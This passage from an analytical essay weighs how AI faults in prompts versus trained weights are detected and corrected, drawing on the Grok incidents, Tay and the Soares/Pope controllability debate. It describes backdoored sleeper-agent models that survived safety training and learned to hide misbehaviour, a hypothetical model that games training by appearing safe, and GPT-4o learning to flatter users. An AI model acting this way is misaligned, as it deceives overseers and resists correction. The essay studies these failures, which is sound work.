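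Whether a fault is in the prompt or the weights still affects detection indirectly. A new line in a prompt takes effect at once, so users can compare today's replies with yesterday's. Training can strengthen a habit a little with each new model, or the habit can be there from the first release, so that users never see the model without it. Faults that are hard to notice may therefore be more common in the weights than in prompts. If so, a record made up mostly of prompt faults would make detection look easier than it is.

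### Whether faults in the weights give themselves away

Some trained-in faults might be easier to find than a bad instruction, because training on one subject can affect many others. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and somebody who never looked at that code could still have noticed from the models' other answers that something was wrong. But models trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present behaved normally without it, so developers cannot count on a fault in the weights showing up widely.

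Developers can also search for faults without waiting for a complaint. Pope and Belrose (2023) point out in *AI is easy to control* that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on a model and reset its memory after each one, which nobody can do with a person. Byrnes (2023) replies in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that this may not work with future AI that keeps learning while people use it, because what it learns would make it somewhat different from the system researchers tested. Byrnes finds many of the optimists' claims plausible for AI trained like current language models, which include Grok.

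Deliberate searches have had mixed results, even on current models. The agent in AuditBench often failed even though it had been told there was something to find. Newer tools have done much better on some of the same models. But a developer checking a new model does not know whether there is anything to find, and may not think to ask about bombs when testing a generator.

The third reply is that developers have access to the weights, a kind of access evolution never had. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, answers that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Soares thinks researchers could eventually understand them, but expects that knowledge to make models more capable before it makes them safe. In a comment on the same page, Pope objects that Soares has misread the argument, which is about training, not inspection. Pope thinks gradient descent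 gives developers control even if they do not understand how the model works.

That is true of faults that affect the score. In a simple form of training, the model's total error is an average over *N* training examples:

*L*(*W*) = (1/*N*) × [ℓ(*x*₁; *W*) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ; *W*)]

Here *W* is the weights, and ℓ(*x*; *W*) is the error the model makes on example *x*. Gradient descent changes *W* in whichever direction reduces *L* fastest. If a trigger appears in none of the examples, *L* does not measure the model's response to it. Training may still change that response by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes, and Belrose expects training to remove mechanisms that do not help reduce *L*.

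The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. Correcting one model only made it more careful about when it misbehaved, according to PC Gamer's *AI researchers find AI models learning their safety techniques*. The researchers had planted those backdoors, so the experiment does not prove that ordinary training creates them.

If a fault raises the score, gradient descent strengthens it. GPT-4o learned to flatter users this way, because they clicked thumbs-up on flattering answers. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a more worrying version, in which a capable model understands how its developers train it and earns the best score by appearing safe. An honest model and a deceptive one would then get the same reward. Gradient descent is a powerful way to repair a fault, but only after someone notices the fault and makes the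 training score penalize it.

### Finding a fault and preventing the next one

Quick detection limits the damage only if the failures before the first report are bearable. A hundred irrelevant remarks about South Africa are embarrassing, but a hundred deletions of hospital records by an autonomous system could do lasting harm within minutes.

Soares makes this point about AI powerful enough to overthrow human control, since nobody could then "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between harmless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down, but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that range, where people can still see problems and correct them. That would give companies more chances to learn from faults, provided the faults show up during that time and the companies use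 those chances.

xAI's record on learning is poor. It promised new safeguards after the South Africa replies in May, and eight weeks later Grok was praising Hitler. Zvi, counting the February instruction as the first incident, wrote that "Three (escalating) times is enemy action." Users had found each fault quickly, which shortened the incidents but did nothing to stop the next one.

The industry had also seen this kind of failure before. As 80,000 Hours points out, trolls got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to deny the Holocaust in 2016, and Tay stayed online for 16 hours. Tay used much older technology, but a company launching a bot on the same social network nine years later had good reason to expect trolls.

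A company can stop a faulty prompt instruction from returning by deleting it from its code and checking the complete text that the model receives, but a trained-in habit can return without anyone adding anything, as the habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models did in GPT-5.5.
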